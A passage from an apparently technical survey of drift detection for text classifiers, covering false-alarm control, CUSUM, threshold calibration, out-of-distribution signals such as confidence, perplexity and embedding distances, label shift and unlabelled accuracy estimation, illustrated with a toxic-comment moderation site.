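A 5% level means a 5% chance of a false alarm in one test. If the site runs one test a day and nothing changes, it will average 1.5 false alarms in 30 days. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 79%. The risk also grows with the number of signals. If each of the seven signals in *DriftGuard* had a 5% chance of a false alarm and they were independent, at least one would raise a false alarm in 30% of checks. Xin and colleagues describe their thresholds as settings for risk tolerance, so the thresholds have no known false-alarm rate.

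Ackerman and colleagues calculated in 2020 that 81 independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm 98.4% of the time. The rate is lower when the tests share data, but still well above 5%. In a simulation, the team drew 10,000 sequences of 100 random numbers from a distribution with a mean of zero. They tested whether the mean differed from zero after the 20th number in each sequence and after every later one. About 23% of the sequences produced a false alarm when each test was at the 5% level, and 3.6% did at the 0.5% level.

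They argue that a monitor should instead guarantee a certain average run length, the average number of observations between false alarms. One false alarm per 100 observations may look good in a short experiment, but on a site with 5,000 comments a day it would mean 50 false alarms a day. One per 5,000 observations would mean one a day.

*Sequential Drift Detection in Deep Learning Classifiers* (2020) controls the run length with Ross and Adams's change point model. After each new confidence score, the method splits the whole sequence at every possible point, compares the scores before and after each split, and keeps the largest difference. It raises an alarm if that difference exceeds a threshold that rises over time. The thresholds keep the chance of a false alarm the same at every step, provided none has occurred yet. If that chance is 1 in 5,000, false alarms come 5,000 scores apart on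 average. The split with the largest difference also estimates when the change began, so the site's staff know which comments to read.

Ackerman and colleagues then tested change point models on digit classifiers, each trained on nine of the ten digits. Each stream had 1,000 confidence scores for familiar digits, followed by 1,000 in which the missing digit also appeared. A change point model that compared whole distributions raised a false alarm in close to the intended 5% of streams, and one that compared averages did so in about 10%. Ordinary t-tests, repeated without adjustment, had a false alarm rate far above 5%. One version of the t-test, which tried every split of the data without raising its threshold, almost always raised an alarm before the missing digit appeared.

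Their change point models rarely missed the new digit, but took longer to detect it when it arrived gradually or made up only a quarter of the images. Ackerman and colleagues also selected up to ten suspicious images for the user to inspect, based on which confidence levels had become more common. In many cases, 60% or more of these images showed the new digit. Their later paper, *Automatically detecting data drift in machine learning classifiers*, again uses change point models. It adds one more unfamiliar input to each successive batch of 20, because they consider gradual change harder to detect than sudden change.

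### Adding up small changes with CUSUM

Splitting the full history after every comment takes a lot of computation. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a much cheaper method that dates from 1954. To detect a fall in confidence, it keeps a running total $S_t$:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + \mu_0 - k - x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the latest score, $\mu_0$ is the normal average and $k$ is an allowance for ordinary variation. The monitor raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold $h$.

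Suppose the site applies this to its daily average confidence, which is normally 90%, with an allowance of 1 point and a threshold of 5 points. If the daily average falls to 88%, each day adds 90 − 1 − 88 = 1 point, and the total passes 5 on the sixth day. A monitor that raises an alarm only when a day's average is below 85% would miss this drop. On normal days the total tends to shrink back to zero, because the allowance makes the average contribution negative. A second total with the signs reversed can detect a rise in confidence.

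Leong compared CUSUM with a KS test on windows of 100 scores in a simulation where a constant share of shifted texts entered a stream. The KS test detected at least 80% of the streams only once shifted texts made up 20% of the traffic. CUSUM reached the same detection rate at 4%, although it took about 930 texts to raise the alarm. The limit on $D$ explains most of this difference. A 4% share can move $D$ by at most 0.04, far less than chance does in a window of 100, while CUSUM adds up small differences over hundreds of texts.

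The simulation favours CUSUM in some respects. It drew the scores from a bell curve cut off at the ends rather than from a real classifier, and it started each detector when the shifted texts began to arrive. The result is a reason to try CUSUM against slow contamination, but it isn't evidence that CUSUM works on real traffic.

CUSUM also raises false alarms. With a threshold of 5 points, an unlucky run of days will eventually cause one, so the site still has to choose a threshold that makes them rare enough.

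### Setting thresholds from streams without a shift

A direct way to choose a threshold is to run the monitor on data without drift. Leong ran the full monitor on 50 streams of harmless prompts, recorded the largest value of $D$ in each, and set the threshold at the 97th percentile of these 50 maxima. This accounts for overlapping windows and repeated tests without a formula for either, because the trial runs include both.

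The resulting thresholds can be much higher than those for a single test. In one of these experiments, with 100 scores on each side, the calibrated threshold was 0.292 instead of 0.192. Shifted texts that make up 30% of a stream can barely raise $D$ that high, and the monitor detected them in only 4 of 10 streams. A reference of 500 scores lowered the threshold to 0.187, and the monitor then detected the shifted texts in all 10 streams.

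The trial streams also have to be as long as the streams in the planned use, since a longer stream gives $D$ more chances to reach a high value. When Leong set the threshold from streams of 800 texts instead of 500, the detection rate for 15% contamination fell from 57% to 37%. With only 50 streams, the 97th percentile of the maxima depends on the two or three most extreme streams, so another 50 could give a noticeably different threshold.

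The comment site should cut its trial streams from stretches of past traffic in their original order. Comments under the same article resemble each other, so windows of real traffic vary more than windows of shuffled comments, and a threshold set on shuffled comments would be too low. In Leong's tests, traffic that arrived in blocks of similar texts caused alarms.

A betting test can limit the chance of a false alarm to 5%, however long the stream runs. The monitor starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets on each new score that the average has changed. It raises an alarm if the money reaches 20 units. If nothing has changed, the bets are fair on average, and the chance of ever reaching that level is at most 5%. This guarantee requires the true normal average, but a site has only an estimate. In Leong's simulations, false alarms occurred in up to 0.8% of streams when the average was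 known, and in 1.0–4.5% when it was estimated from 500 scores. The betting test also took longer to detect sudden shifts, averaging 35.7 texts compared with 27.5 for a KS monitor with the same reference scores.

### Fixed thresholds and small batches

Many teams use a fixed threshold from industry practice instead of calibrating one. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, studied how often this causes false alarms. The study used tabular data instead of text, from a census-based dataset called Adult Income with 14 features such as age. Singh drew a batch from the reference data for each of 30 simulated days, so any alarm was false.

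The population stability index (PSI), a common choice in credit scoring, did worst. It sorts values into $B$ bins and compares the share $q_i$ of new values in each bin with the reference share $p_i$:

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_{i=1}^{B} (q_i - p_i)\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

With ten bins and the usual alarm threshold of 0.2, PSI raised alarms on all 30 days when batches had 50 records, on 29 days with 100 records, on about 12 days with 150 and on fewer than two with 200. With 300 or more records, it raised none.

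These results should largely apply to confidence scores too, because they come from sampling noise, not the type of data. With ten equally filled bins and a large reference, PSI averages roughly 9 divided by the batch size when nothing has changed. For a batch of 50 scores that is 0.18, just below the alarm threshold, so a PSI monitor on a single type of score would raise a false alarm in about a third of checks. With 14 features, a false alarm on at least one is almost certain. For 500 scores the average is 0.018. At that size, a fixed PSI threshold has the advantage that trivial changes don't trigger an alarm, whereas they can with a KS test at a fixed significance level.

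Singh's figures for the KS test are harder to use. The paper reports that the Bonferroni correction substantially reduced false alarms, but its detailed results give the same KS counts with and without the correction at every batch size. The counts are also surprisingly low, at no more than 0.4 days in 30. One test per day at the 5% level should give about 1.5, and 14 separate tests should give many more.

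### A test on four safety classifiers

Leong's main experiment applied a KS monitor to four safety classifiers, which label users' chatbot prompts as safe or unsafe. The monitor tracked the probability that each classifier assigned to the unsafe class. DeBERTa and Text-Moderation are small text classifiers with 86 million parameters each. Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma are language models with 8 and 9 billion parameters, respectively. The single-author preprint was posted in June 2026 and later corrected.

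Each stream began with 500 harmless prompts, and 300 shifted ones followed. The first 100 or 200 scores served as the frozen reference, and the monitor compared them with a sliding window of the same size. There were five kinds of shifted text:

- harmful prompts that a language model had paraphrased
- prompts in Singlish, a form of English spoken in Singapore that mixes in other languages
- harmful passages placed inside long harmless texts
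- known jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a chatbot's safety rules
- harmful prompts with an added string of characters meant to mislead a classifier

The 800 tests covered every combination of four classifiers, five kinds of shift and two window sizes, with 20 random repetitions of each. A detection counted only if the alarm came after the shift began and a paired stream without a shift caused no alarm. The monitor detected the shift in 694 tests (86.8%). The average delay was 39.7 prompts with windows of 100 and 45.6 with windows of 200.

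The monitor eventually raised an alarm in all 800 shifted streams, so none of the 106 failures was a missed shift. In 68 cells the alarm came too early, and in 45 the paired stream also caused an alarm (7 cells had both problems). A lower threshold would therefore have made the result worse.

The absence of missed shifts is less impressive because the reference prompts were harmless and the shifted ones mostly harmful. Even a flawless classifier would score the harmless prompts near 0 and the harmful ones near 1, so $D$ would rise quickly and cause an alarm while accuracy stayed at 100%. The experiment shows how fast a KS monitor detects a constructed change in scores but, as Leong says, does not measure whether it detects a loss of accuracy.

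The table gives the average delay in prompts, across both window sizes, and the share of paired streams with a false alarm.

| Classifier | Paraphrases | Singlish | Long texts | Jailbreaks | Added strings | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 28.4 | 32.2 | 24.5 | 23.5 | 36.5 | 9.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 34.6 | 33.2 | 29.6 | 24.8 | 25.3 | 2.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 69.6 | 93.9 | 47.2 | 42.4 | 27.9 | 3.0% |
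| ShieldGemma | 85.6 | 83.3 | 43.9 | 27.6 | 27.7 | 8.0% |

No classifier was always the fastest. Paraphrases took more than twice as long to detect with the two language models as with DeBERTa, but the added strings took longest with DeBERTa. A delay measured on one classifier is therefore a poor guide to the delay on another. The figures for long texts need particular care because the software cut every text after 1,000 characters, so in 200 of the 300 long texts the classifiers received only the harmless part. In a checked sample, 14–20% of the paraphrases were refusals by the model asked to write them. Removing the refusals that Leong identified changed the delays little for the two classifiers tested.

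All of these shifts were sudden. When the shifted texts entered gradually over 200 steps, the delay for DeBERTa on paraphrases rose to 210 steps, and the monitor missed one stream in ten.

The false-alarm rates of 2.0–9.5% are for streams of 500 prompts, and a site with 5,000 comments a day would fill ten such streams daily. If the streams were independent and each had DeBERTa's rate of 9.5%, the chance of at least one false alarm on any given day would be 63%. At a rate of 2.0%, it would be 18%. Some prompts appeared both in the streams used to set the thresholds and in those used to test them, so the rates on fresh prompts could be higher.

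Mixed traffic had a larger effect. Leong built a stream of harmless prompts from five sources, including general chat, code and creative writing, and scored it with DeBERTa. The KS monitor's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. The rate could be higher on real traffic, because the experiment left out any prompt that DeBERTa classified as unsafe, which removed 62% of the creative writing. Resetting the threshold on a sample of the mixed traffic lowered the experiment's false-alarm rate to 2.6%.

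It is unclear how well CUSUM works on mixed traffic. Its false-alarm rate rose to nearly 100% in one run, but only from 6.1% to 6.6% in another run of nominally the same experiment. Leong did not resolve the conflict and makes no claim about CUSUM's robustness. A team that wants CUSUM for its sensitivity to slow changes would first have to test it on their own traffic.

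## Which kinds of shift in text do the scores reveal?

A monitor can detect a shift only if the shift changes the classifier's scores. Softmax confidence and logits usually change when texts from new classes arrive. They change less when familiar classes appear in a new topic or style, and confidence can stay the same when only the class proportions change. Concept drift alone doesn't change the scores, because the texts stay the same and only their correct labels change.

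### New classes and new domains

Arora, Huang and He compared softmax confidence with a measure of how unusual a text's wording is. In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, they fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a language model with 110 million parameters, to classify texts from one dataset, and recorded its confidence on texts from another. They also fine-tuned GPT-2 small, a model of similar size, to predict the next token in the first dataset, and measured its perplexity on the second. For a text of $T$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, perplexity is

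$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 50 means that, on average, each token was as hard to predict as a random pick from 50 equally likely tokens. Perplexity measures how probable the text is, regardless of its class.

The study covered 14 pairs of English datasets. Two pairs had semantic shift. In these, the team trained on the five most common categories of a news collection, or on four of the 14 classes in DBPedia, a collection of Wikipedia texts, and treated the remaining classes as foreign. The other 12 pairs had background shift. The team paired the review datasets SST-2, IMDB and Yelp with one another, and did the same with the sentence-pair datasets MNLI, SNLI and RTE. The table gives the AUROC of each signal and, for background shift, the change in the classifier's accuracy.

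| Trained on | Tested on | Confidence | Perplexity | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, 5 classes | News, other classes | 78.9% | 60.2% | – |
| DBPedia, 4 classes | DBPedia, other classes | 88.8% | 75.4% | – |
| SNLI | RTE | 78.7% | 94.6% | −22.6 points |
| SNLI | MNLI | 75.6% | 96.7% | −12.2 |
| Yelp | SST-2 | 85.9% | 98.9% | −9.3 |
| MNLI | RTE | 76.5% | 68.0% | −8.3 |
| IMDB | SST-2 | 82.6% | 96.9% | −6.3 |
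| Yelp | IMDB | 61.8% | 86.6% | −5.0 |
| MNLI | SNLI | 56.1% | 75.7% | −4.4 |
| SST-2 | IMDB | 66.2% | 97.9% | −1.8 |
| IMDB | Yelp | 67.1% | 77.9% | −0.1 |
| SST-2 | Yelp | 57.5% | 98.7% | +0.6 |
| RTE | MNLI | 55.5% | 81.4% | +2.2 |
| RTE | SNLI | 45.1% | 81.2% | +6.9 |

Confidence did better than perplexity on both pairs with new classes, by 19 and 13 points. Perplexity did better on 11 of the 12 pairs with background shift, averaging 87.9% against 67.4% for confidence. The datasets in these background pairs differed clearly in wording, since the word-count model that separated SST-2 from Yelp had an AUROC of at least 96.7% on every pair.

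The last column shows that confidence mostly missed shifts that did little harm to accuracy. Its AUROC was at least 75.6% on the five pairs where accuracy fell by more than 6 points, and at most 67.1% on the other seven. According to Arora and colleagues, this is because a well-calibrated classifier should also be confident on texts from a new source that it classifies correctly. An operator who wants to know about every new source of text would choose perplexity, while one who cares only about accuracy might prefer confidence. But the AUROC of confidence doesn't measure how much accuracy fell, since it was higher for the 9.3-point loss from Yelp to SST-2 than for the 22.6-point loss from SNLI to RTE.

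The team also varied the size of each kind of shift. They appended 25 to 200 words from Wikipedia to one set of film reviews and the same amount of online comments to another. Longer additions made the two sets easier to separate by perplexity, but had less effect on confidence. When they moved more news categories from the familiar set to the unfamiliar set, confidence was more sensitive than perplexity.

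### Why confidence can ignore a change of style

This reversal follows from what a classifier estimates. Let $x_s$ stand for the semantic features of a text and $x_b$ for its background features. If the two are independent within each class, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(y \mid x) \propto p(x_s \mid y)\, p(x_b \mid y)\, p(y)$$

Background features by definition have the same distribution in every class, so $p(x_b \mid y)$ is the same number for each $y$. It cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to one, which leaves

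$$p(y \mid x) \propto p(x_s \mid y)\, p(y)$$

The crude classifier predicts "non-toxic" with 66% confidence when it finds the word "clown". Suppose one comment in 1,000 also mentions a games console, whether it is toxic or not. For a comment with both words, the two terms are 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.001 for toxic and 0.95 × 0.01 × 0.001 for non-toxic. The factor of 0.001 cancels, so the confidence is still 66%. But the combination is 1,000 times rarer than "clown" alone, so perplexity would be higher. If the site opens a video-game section, perplexity can rise sharply while confidence stays the same.

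Arora and colleagues checked this argument in a simulation with two classes and 200 features. The best possible classifier gives the background features a weight of zero, so its confidence was no better than guessing at detecting shifts in those features, however large the shifts were.

In practice, a classifier's scores can also respond to background features. If game comments in the training data were toxic more often than others, "console" would count as evidence of toxicity, and an increase in game comments would change the scores. A classifier may also retain some background information that it doesn't need. When the team used larger models to separate IMDB from Yelp reviews, confidence worked much better and closed the gap with perplexity. They suspect that the larger classifier had learned some background features. Larger models hardly changed how well confidence detected new news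 categories.

### Texts written to expose a classifier's weaknesses

Both signals did badly on challenge data, which researchers design to exploit shortcuts that classifiers take. One of the eight sets contained IMDB reviews that people had edited as little as possible to reverse their sentiment. The other seven targeted the MNLI classifier. HANS, for example, contains sentence pairs built from templates, in which the second sentence reuses words from the first but does not follow from it. Other sets added misspellings or a phrase such as "and true is true".

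The AUROC of confidence ranged from 51.6% to 75.8%, and was below 64% on seven of the eight sets. HANS is full of sentence pairs that share words, so a classifier that has learned to treat shared words as a sign of entailment can be confident and wrong there. The AUROC of perplexity was 98.3% on HANS but below 50% on six sets, where perplexity tended to rank the shifted texts as more familiar than the MNLI pairs. It was only 4.5% on a set built around antonyms, where the two sentences in each pair are nearly the same and a language model can easily predict the second from the first. Arora and colleagues point out that an attacker could use repetition to get past a perplexity detector.

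These results also limit the rule that perplexity is better for background shift. The paper classifies five of the eight challenge sets as background shift, and confidence did better than perplexity on four of them. The rule fits a change of domain, such as film reviews to business reviews, but not every change that leaves the correct label unchanged.

### Distances between embeddings

Later studies added a signal from inside the model, the embedding, which is the list of numbers that the last layer turns into logits. A detector can treat a text as foreign if its embedding lies far from those of the training texts. One way to measure this is the distance to the $k$-th nearest training text, known as the kNN distance. Another is the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class centre:

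$$\min_c\; (h-\mu_c)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (h-\mu_c)$$

Here $h$ is the embedding of the new text, $\mu_c$ is the average embedding of class $c$, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the training embeddings. Dividing by the covariance gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training texts vary little.

Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, measured these distances in RoBERTa without training it on the task. They used 20 Newsgroups posts as the familiar texts and compared them with seven other collections. At a threshold that accepted 95% of the posts, both distances accepted 1–2% of the IMDB reviews and, to the precision reported, none of the texts from the other six collections. With IMDB as the familiar set, the Mahalanobis distance accepted 0.4% of SST-2 reviews and the kNN distance 21%.

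The untrained detector failed on new classes from the same source. When Uppaal and colleagues split one news collection into familiar and foreign categories, it accepted 94% of the foreign headlines by Mahalanobis distance and 85% by kNN distance. After standard fine-tuning on the familiar categories, both figures fell to about 47%. Their plots suggest this is because RoBERTa's pretraining on general text puts each domain in its own cluster, while fine-tuning splits a domain into one cluster per class. After fine-tuning, texts from a new domain fall between these clusters, closer to the familiar texts than before.

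Some of the near-perfect results come from easy comparisons, because most of the seven foreign collections are for other tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another or classifying requests to a virtual assistant. Arora and colleagues excluded such changes of task because users usually know what a classifier is for. A shop's complaints classifier is unlikely to receive sentence pairs to compare, but it may well receive complaints in a slightly different style.

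*Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tested the trade-off on eight pairs, four with background shift and four with new classes. The table gives the average share of foreign texts accepted at a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar ones. Lower is better, and random guessing gives 95%.

| Signal | Background shift | New classes |
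|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 88.9% | 56.9% |
| Energy score | 89.1% | 54.2% |
| Perplexity | 65.8% | 93.4% |
| Mahalanobis distance, pretrained model | 29.9% | 70.7% |
| Mahalanobis distance, fine-tuned model | 81.0% | 33.9% |
| kNN distance, pretrained model | 28.7% | 63.9% |
| kNN distance, fine-tuned model | 81.0% | 32.8% |
| GNOME | 36.9% | 36.1% |

The energy score uses the overall level of the logits, but it did no better than confidence under background shift. Fine-tuned distances did much better than both scores on new classes, but nearly as badly as them on background shift. Pretrained distances were weak on new classes rather than on background shift.

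To find out what fine-tuning removes, Chen and colleagues took RoBERTa's embeddings at several points during training on SST-2 and tried to predict from them how long a sentence was and whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. As training went on, accuracy on sentiment rose, but these predictions got worse, and so did the detection of IMDB reviews as foreign. Length alone nearly identifies the source, since IMDB reviews average 230 tokens and SST-2 reviews average 19. The decline is a correlation, but an intervention also suggests that losing pretrained features weakens the detection of background shift. When the team trained the last layer first, which helps to preserve those features, the Mahalanobis distance accepted 60.3% of foreign texts under background shift instead of 81.0%. However, it accepted more texts from new classes, 41.6% instead of 33.9%.

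GNOME, the paper's own score, computes the Mahalanobis distance in both the pretrained and the fine-tuned model, standardises each distance on familiar validation texts, and averages the two, which avoids having to choose between them. It needs no examples of foreign text, but every input has to go through a second model. The result is close to that of the better distance in both columns, though it varies with the language model used. With BERT-base in place of RoBERTa-base, GNOME accepted 65.4% of foreign texts under background shift, and with the larger RoBERTa it accepted 54.1%.

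The results most relevant to the comment site are worse than the averages. Two of the background pairs combined toxic-comment data from Twitter with comments from Wikipedia. On these pairs, a detector using confidence accepted 90% and 96% of the foreign texts, about as many as guessing would. With the best of the other signals, the rate was 33% on one pair and 74% on the other, and with GNOME it was 53% and 86%.

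Baran and colleagues also found that the advantage of the energy score depends on the kind of shift. On six dataset pairs with new topics, energy averaged an AUROC of 95.7%, compared with 93.0% for confidence. On six pairs of review datasets with background shift, energy averaged 81.3% and confidence 81.9%. The kNN distance did better than both, averaging 96.6% on new topics and 92.3% under background shift, even though it used fine-tuned embeddings. In tests by Chen and colleagues, the same kind of distance reached only 72.6% under background shift, so the harm from fine-tuning seems to vary a lot with the data and the training.

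Even the baseline figures vary between studies. The six review pairs combine the same three datasets that Arora and colleagues used, and both teams fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, yet confidence averaged 81.9% in one study and 70.2% in the other. This gap of nearly 12 points on nominally the same test is larger than many of the differences between methods.

Baran's team also tried more extreme inputs on a classifier of English news headlines. Texts in other languages were easy to detect, with an AUROC of 95.1% for confidence and 99.6% for the kNN distance. Nonsense made of random words from the familiar news categories was much harder to detect, at 59.0% and 67.6%. Presumably the classifier relies on which words occur and makes little use of their order. A software fault that scrambled the words of every comment might therefore trigger no alarm.

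Work since 2025 has not produced a signal that handles every case. *AP-OOD* (2026) still describes detection methods designed for natural language as underexplored. *Trust The Typical* (2026) applied energy, kNN and Mahalanobis scores to detect unsafe text for LLMs. The kNN distance had a reasonable AUROC on toxicity benchmarks, but at a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar texts, all three scores accepted more than 80% of the foreign ones. Harmful and harmless comments can share a topic and a style, so this task may be closer to detecting a new class than a new domain. Definitions of out-of-distribution text also still differ. *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) counts only semantic shift, so by its definition a perfect detector would ignore the site's new video-game section.

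### From single texts to windows

Embeddings can also show that a whole stream has changed. Greco, Vacchetti and colleagues (2024), in *DriftLens*, fit a multivariate normal distribution to the embeddings from a reference set and another to those from each new window. They then compute the Fréchet distance between the two:

$$d^2 = \|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\bigl(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\bigr)$$

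The first term measures how far the average embedding has moved, and the second measures how much the spread has changed. To set the alarm threshold, the tool draws many windows from data without drift and takes the largest distance among them.

DriftLens repeats the distance calculation for each predicted label, which helps to locate a change. In one demonstration, a news classifier had been trained only on world, business and sports news. When articles on science and technology arrived, the distance grew most for the label "world", then for "business", and hardly at all for "sports". This suggests which labels the classifier had been giving the new articles, and so which of its decisions to check first. Greco and colleagues simulate drift only by adding a class absent from the training data, and their demonstration paper gives no detection rates. DriftLens uses embeddings from the fine-tuned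 classifier, so the findings on fine-tuning suggest that it will detect changes of style less well.

Saeed and colleagues report detection rates from October 2026 for Qwen3-4B and the smaller Qwen3-0.6B. Each stream had 200 familiar items, then 200 of which 25%, 50% or all came from a shifted source. They ran 50 streams for each kind of source at each percentage, with thresholds meant to give false alarms in at most 5% of streams without a shift. The table shows detection rates when all the later items were shifted, with the smaller model first. All rows use CUSUM except the last, which uses the $\chi^2$ test on predicted labels described earlier.

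| Signal | New domain | New classes | New class proportions | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 98%, 97% | 98%, 94% | 0%, 0% | 2%, 5% |
| Entropy | 33%, 6% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 4%, 4% |
| kNN distance | 97%, 98% | 98%, 98% | 0%, 0% | 6%, 5% |
| Learned risk score | 99%, 97% | 100%, 98% | 0%, 0% | 7%, 3% |
| Predicted labels | 97%, 94% | 94%, 98% | 95%, 99% | 6%, 10% |

The kNN distance and the learned risk score detected 97–100% of the streams with new domains or classes, after an average of 2 to 13 items. Confidence did almost as well when every item was shifted. When only half of the items came from new classes, confidence detected 34% of the larger model's streams, while the kNN distance detected all of them.

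The success of confidence on new domains does not necessarily contradict the 2021 results, because these domains were also new tasks. The models had trained on news topics, film reviews and two sets of questions. They then had to sort bank customers' requests into 77 categories and financial tweets into 20, or answer exam questions. The smaller model's accuracy fell from 78.5% to between 19% and 47%. A longer list of options can lower the highest probability even if the style of the text stays the same. The experiment therefore shows that confidence reacts to a drastic change of task, but it provides little evidence about a mild change of style.

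Entropy may have performed poorly because the study normalises it, which usually means dividing it by its maximum, $\log K$ for $K$ options. An entropy of 1.0 becomes 0.72 with four options but only 0.23 with 77. Longer lists of options could therefore hide the extra uncertainty that a monitor is supposed to detect.

Language models, unlike ordinary classifiers, also face a shift when a developer edits the list of options in the prompt. Saeed and colleagues reordered the options, reworded them, added a near-duplicate or removed the correct one. Confidence detected the shift in 34% of these streams on the smaller model and 8% on the larger. The kNN distance detected it in at most 1%, because it used only the embedding of the text, which had not changed. Counting the predicted labels worked best, detecting the shift in 70% of streams on the smaller model and 64% on the larger.

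### A change in class proportions

Confidence and embeddings revealed at most 1% of the changes in class proportions, because each text still resembled the training texts and the models were about as confident as before.

A confusion matrix, which counts the correct and incorrect decisions for each class, shows why the predicted labels do better. Suppose the comment site's classifier flags 80% of toxic comments and wrongly flags 5% of non-toxic ones. The share of toxic comments then rises from 10% to 30%, while the comments within each class look as they did before. For 1,000 comments, the expected counts are:

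| | Flagged before | Cleared before | Flagged after | Cleared after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 80 | 20 | 240 | 60 |
| Non-toxic | 45 | 855 | 35 | 665 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 275 | 725 |

The flagged share rises from 12.5% to 27.5%, and accuracy falls from 93.5% to 90.5%. If $\pi$ is the toxic share, $r$ the rate at which the classifier flags toxic comments and $f$ the rate at which it flags non-toxic ones, the flagged share is

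$$q = \pi r + (1-\pi) f$$

A change of $\Delta$ in the toxic share therefore changes the flagged share by $\Delta(r-f)$, which here is 0.20 × 0.75, or 15 points. In a window of only 50 comments, the site would expect about 6 flagged comments and get about 14. The $\chi^2$ statistic for this difference is around 10, well above the limit of 3.84 for a single test at the 5% level.

The same reasoning applies to confidence. Let $F_{\text{toxic}}(c)$ and $F_{\text{non}}(c)$ be the shares of toxic and non-toxic comments with confidence at or below $c$. Label shift leaves both functions alone and changes only their weights, so the gap that a KS test measures between the old and new streams is, apart from chance,

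$$D = |\Delta|\,\sup_c\,\bigl|F_{\text{toxic}}(c)-F_{\text{non}}(c)\bigr|$$

Suppose 30% of toxic comments and 25% of non-toxic ones have a confidence of 90% or less, and this is the largest gap at any confidence level. Then $D$ is 0.20 × 0.05, or 0.01. With 500 scores in each sample, the KS threshold is 0.086, and the gap between the classes would have to be 0.43 to reach it. So confidence can reveal label shift, but only if one class is much harder for the classifier than the other.

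The toxic probability does not have this problem, because it keeps the direction of the prediction. The classifier gives a toxic probability below 50% to 20% of toxic comments and 95% of non-toxic ones, a difference of 0.75. That gives a $D$ of at least 0.15, enough for an alarm.

The counts can also be used to estimate the new toxic share. Solving the equation for $\pi$ gives

$$\pi = \frac{q-f}{r-f} = \frac{0.275-0.05}{0.80-0.05} = 0.30$$

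With more than two classes, the same step requires inverting the matrix of these rates, as Lipton and colleagues do to estimate class proportions. With two classes, the step fails when $r$ and $f$ are equal. The "clown" classifier, for example, never flags anything, so its label counts stay the same however the text changes.

A change in the counts does not prove label shift, though. The $\chi^2$ test in the stream experiment also raised an alarm for 94–98% of the streams with new domains or new classes. Suppose the toxic share at the comment site stays at 10%, but gamers start writing that they "destroyed" and "murdered" one another, and the classifier now flags 195 of the 900 non-toxic comments instead of 45. It still catches 80 toxic comments, so it flags 275 in total, as before. A site that assumed label shift would conclude that 30% of its comments were toxic and that accuracy was 90.5%,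 when the true figures were 10% and 78.5%.

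## Can confidence tell how far accuracy has fallen?

An accuracy estimate based on label counts assumes label shift. Other methods compare the classifier's confidence scores on new, unlabelled texts with its scores on labelled validation texts. Each of these methods assumes that something about the classifier stays the same.

Suppose the comment site has these figures for its classifier:

| | Validation | Production |
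|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | unknown |
| Average confidence | 94% | 88% |
| Scores below 70% | 10% | 18% |

Three common estimators put the current accuracy at 88%, 84% and 82%.

### Average confidence and its change

The simplest estimate of the classifier's accuracy on the new comments is its average confidence on them, which here is 88%. *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (Guillory, Shankar and colleagues, 2021) derives this estimate from calibration, since a perfectly calibrated classifier's average confidence equals its accuracy. The estimate is also right if overconfidence on some comments cancels out underconfidence on others. But the site has reason to doubt the 88%, because average confidence was already 4 points above accuracy on the validation comments.

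The difference of confidences (DoC) corrects for this. It subtracts the fall in average confidence from the validation accuracy:

$$\widehat{\text{acc}}_{\text{DoC}} = \text{acc}_{\text{val}} - (\text{conf}_{\text{val}} - \text{conf}_{\text{new}}) = 90 - (94 - 88) = 84$$

This is the same as taking the new average confidence and subtracting the 4 points of overconfidence measured on the validation comments. DoC therefore assumes the classifier is still overconfident by 4 points. If it is more overconfident on the new comments, its true accuracy is below 84%.

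Guillory and colleagues also tried a version that does not assume accuracy and confidence fall equally. They measured both falls on several labelled datasets with known shifts, fitted a straight line, and used it to predict the fall in accuracy on a new dataset. If accuracy had fallen by 2 points for every point of confidence on earlier shifts, the site's 6-point fall in confidence would give an estimated accuracy of 78%. This estimate relies on the new shift following the same line as the earlier ones. They fitted their lines on artificially corrupted images and tested them on shifts that arose from how images were collected. They report that DoC reduced the error in predicting accuracy on those natural shifts by 46%, but all their classifiers were image models.

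### Average thresholded confidence

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, count low scores instead of averaging all of them. Their method, average thresholded confidence (ATC), has two steps. It first finds the threshold $t$ at which the share of validation scores below $t$ equals the share of validation errors. It then uses the share of new scores below $t$ as the estimated error rate:

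$$\widehat{\text{acc}}_{\text{ATC}} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\,[\,s(x_i) < t\,]$$

Here $s(x_i)$ is the score of comment $i$, either its confidence or its negative entropy. The site's classifier got 10% of the validation comments wrong, and 10% of the validation scores were below 70%, so $t$ is 70%. In production, 18% of the scores are below 70%, so the estimated accuracy is 82%.

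The threshold does not separate right predictions from wrong ones. The 1,000 validation comments might divide as follows:

| Confidence | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 70% | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| 70% or above | 840 | 60 | 900 |

ATC counts the 60 right predictions below the threshold as errors and the 60 wrong ones above it as correct, so the two mistakes cancel. On new data, it estimates accuracy correctly if those two groups are again equal in size. It doesn't need calibrated confidence, because only the order of the scores matters. With two classes, neither temperature scaling nor using entropy instead of confidence changes that order, so every version of ATC produces the same estimate.

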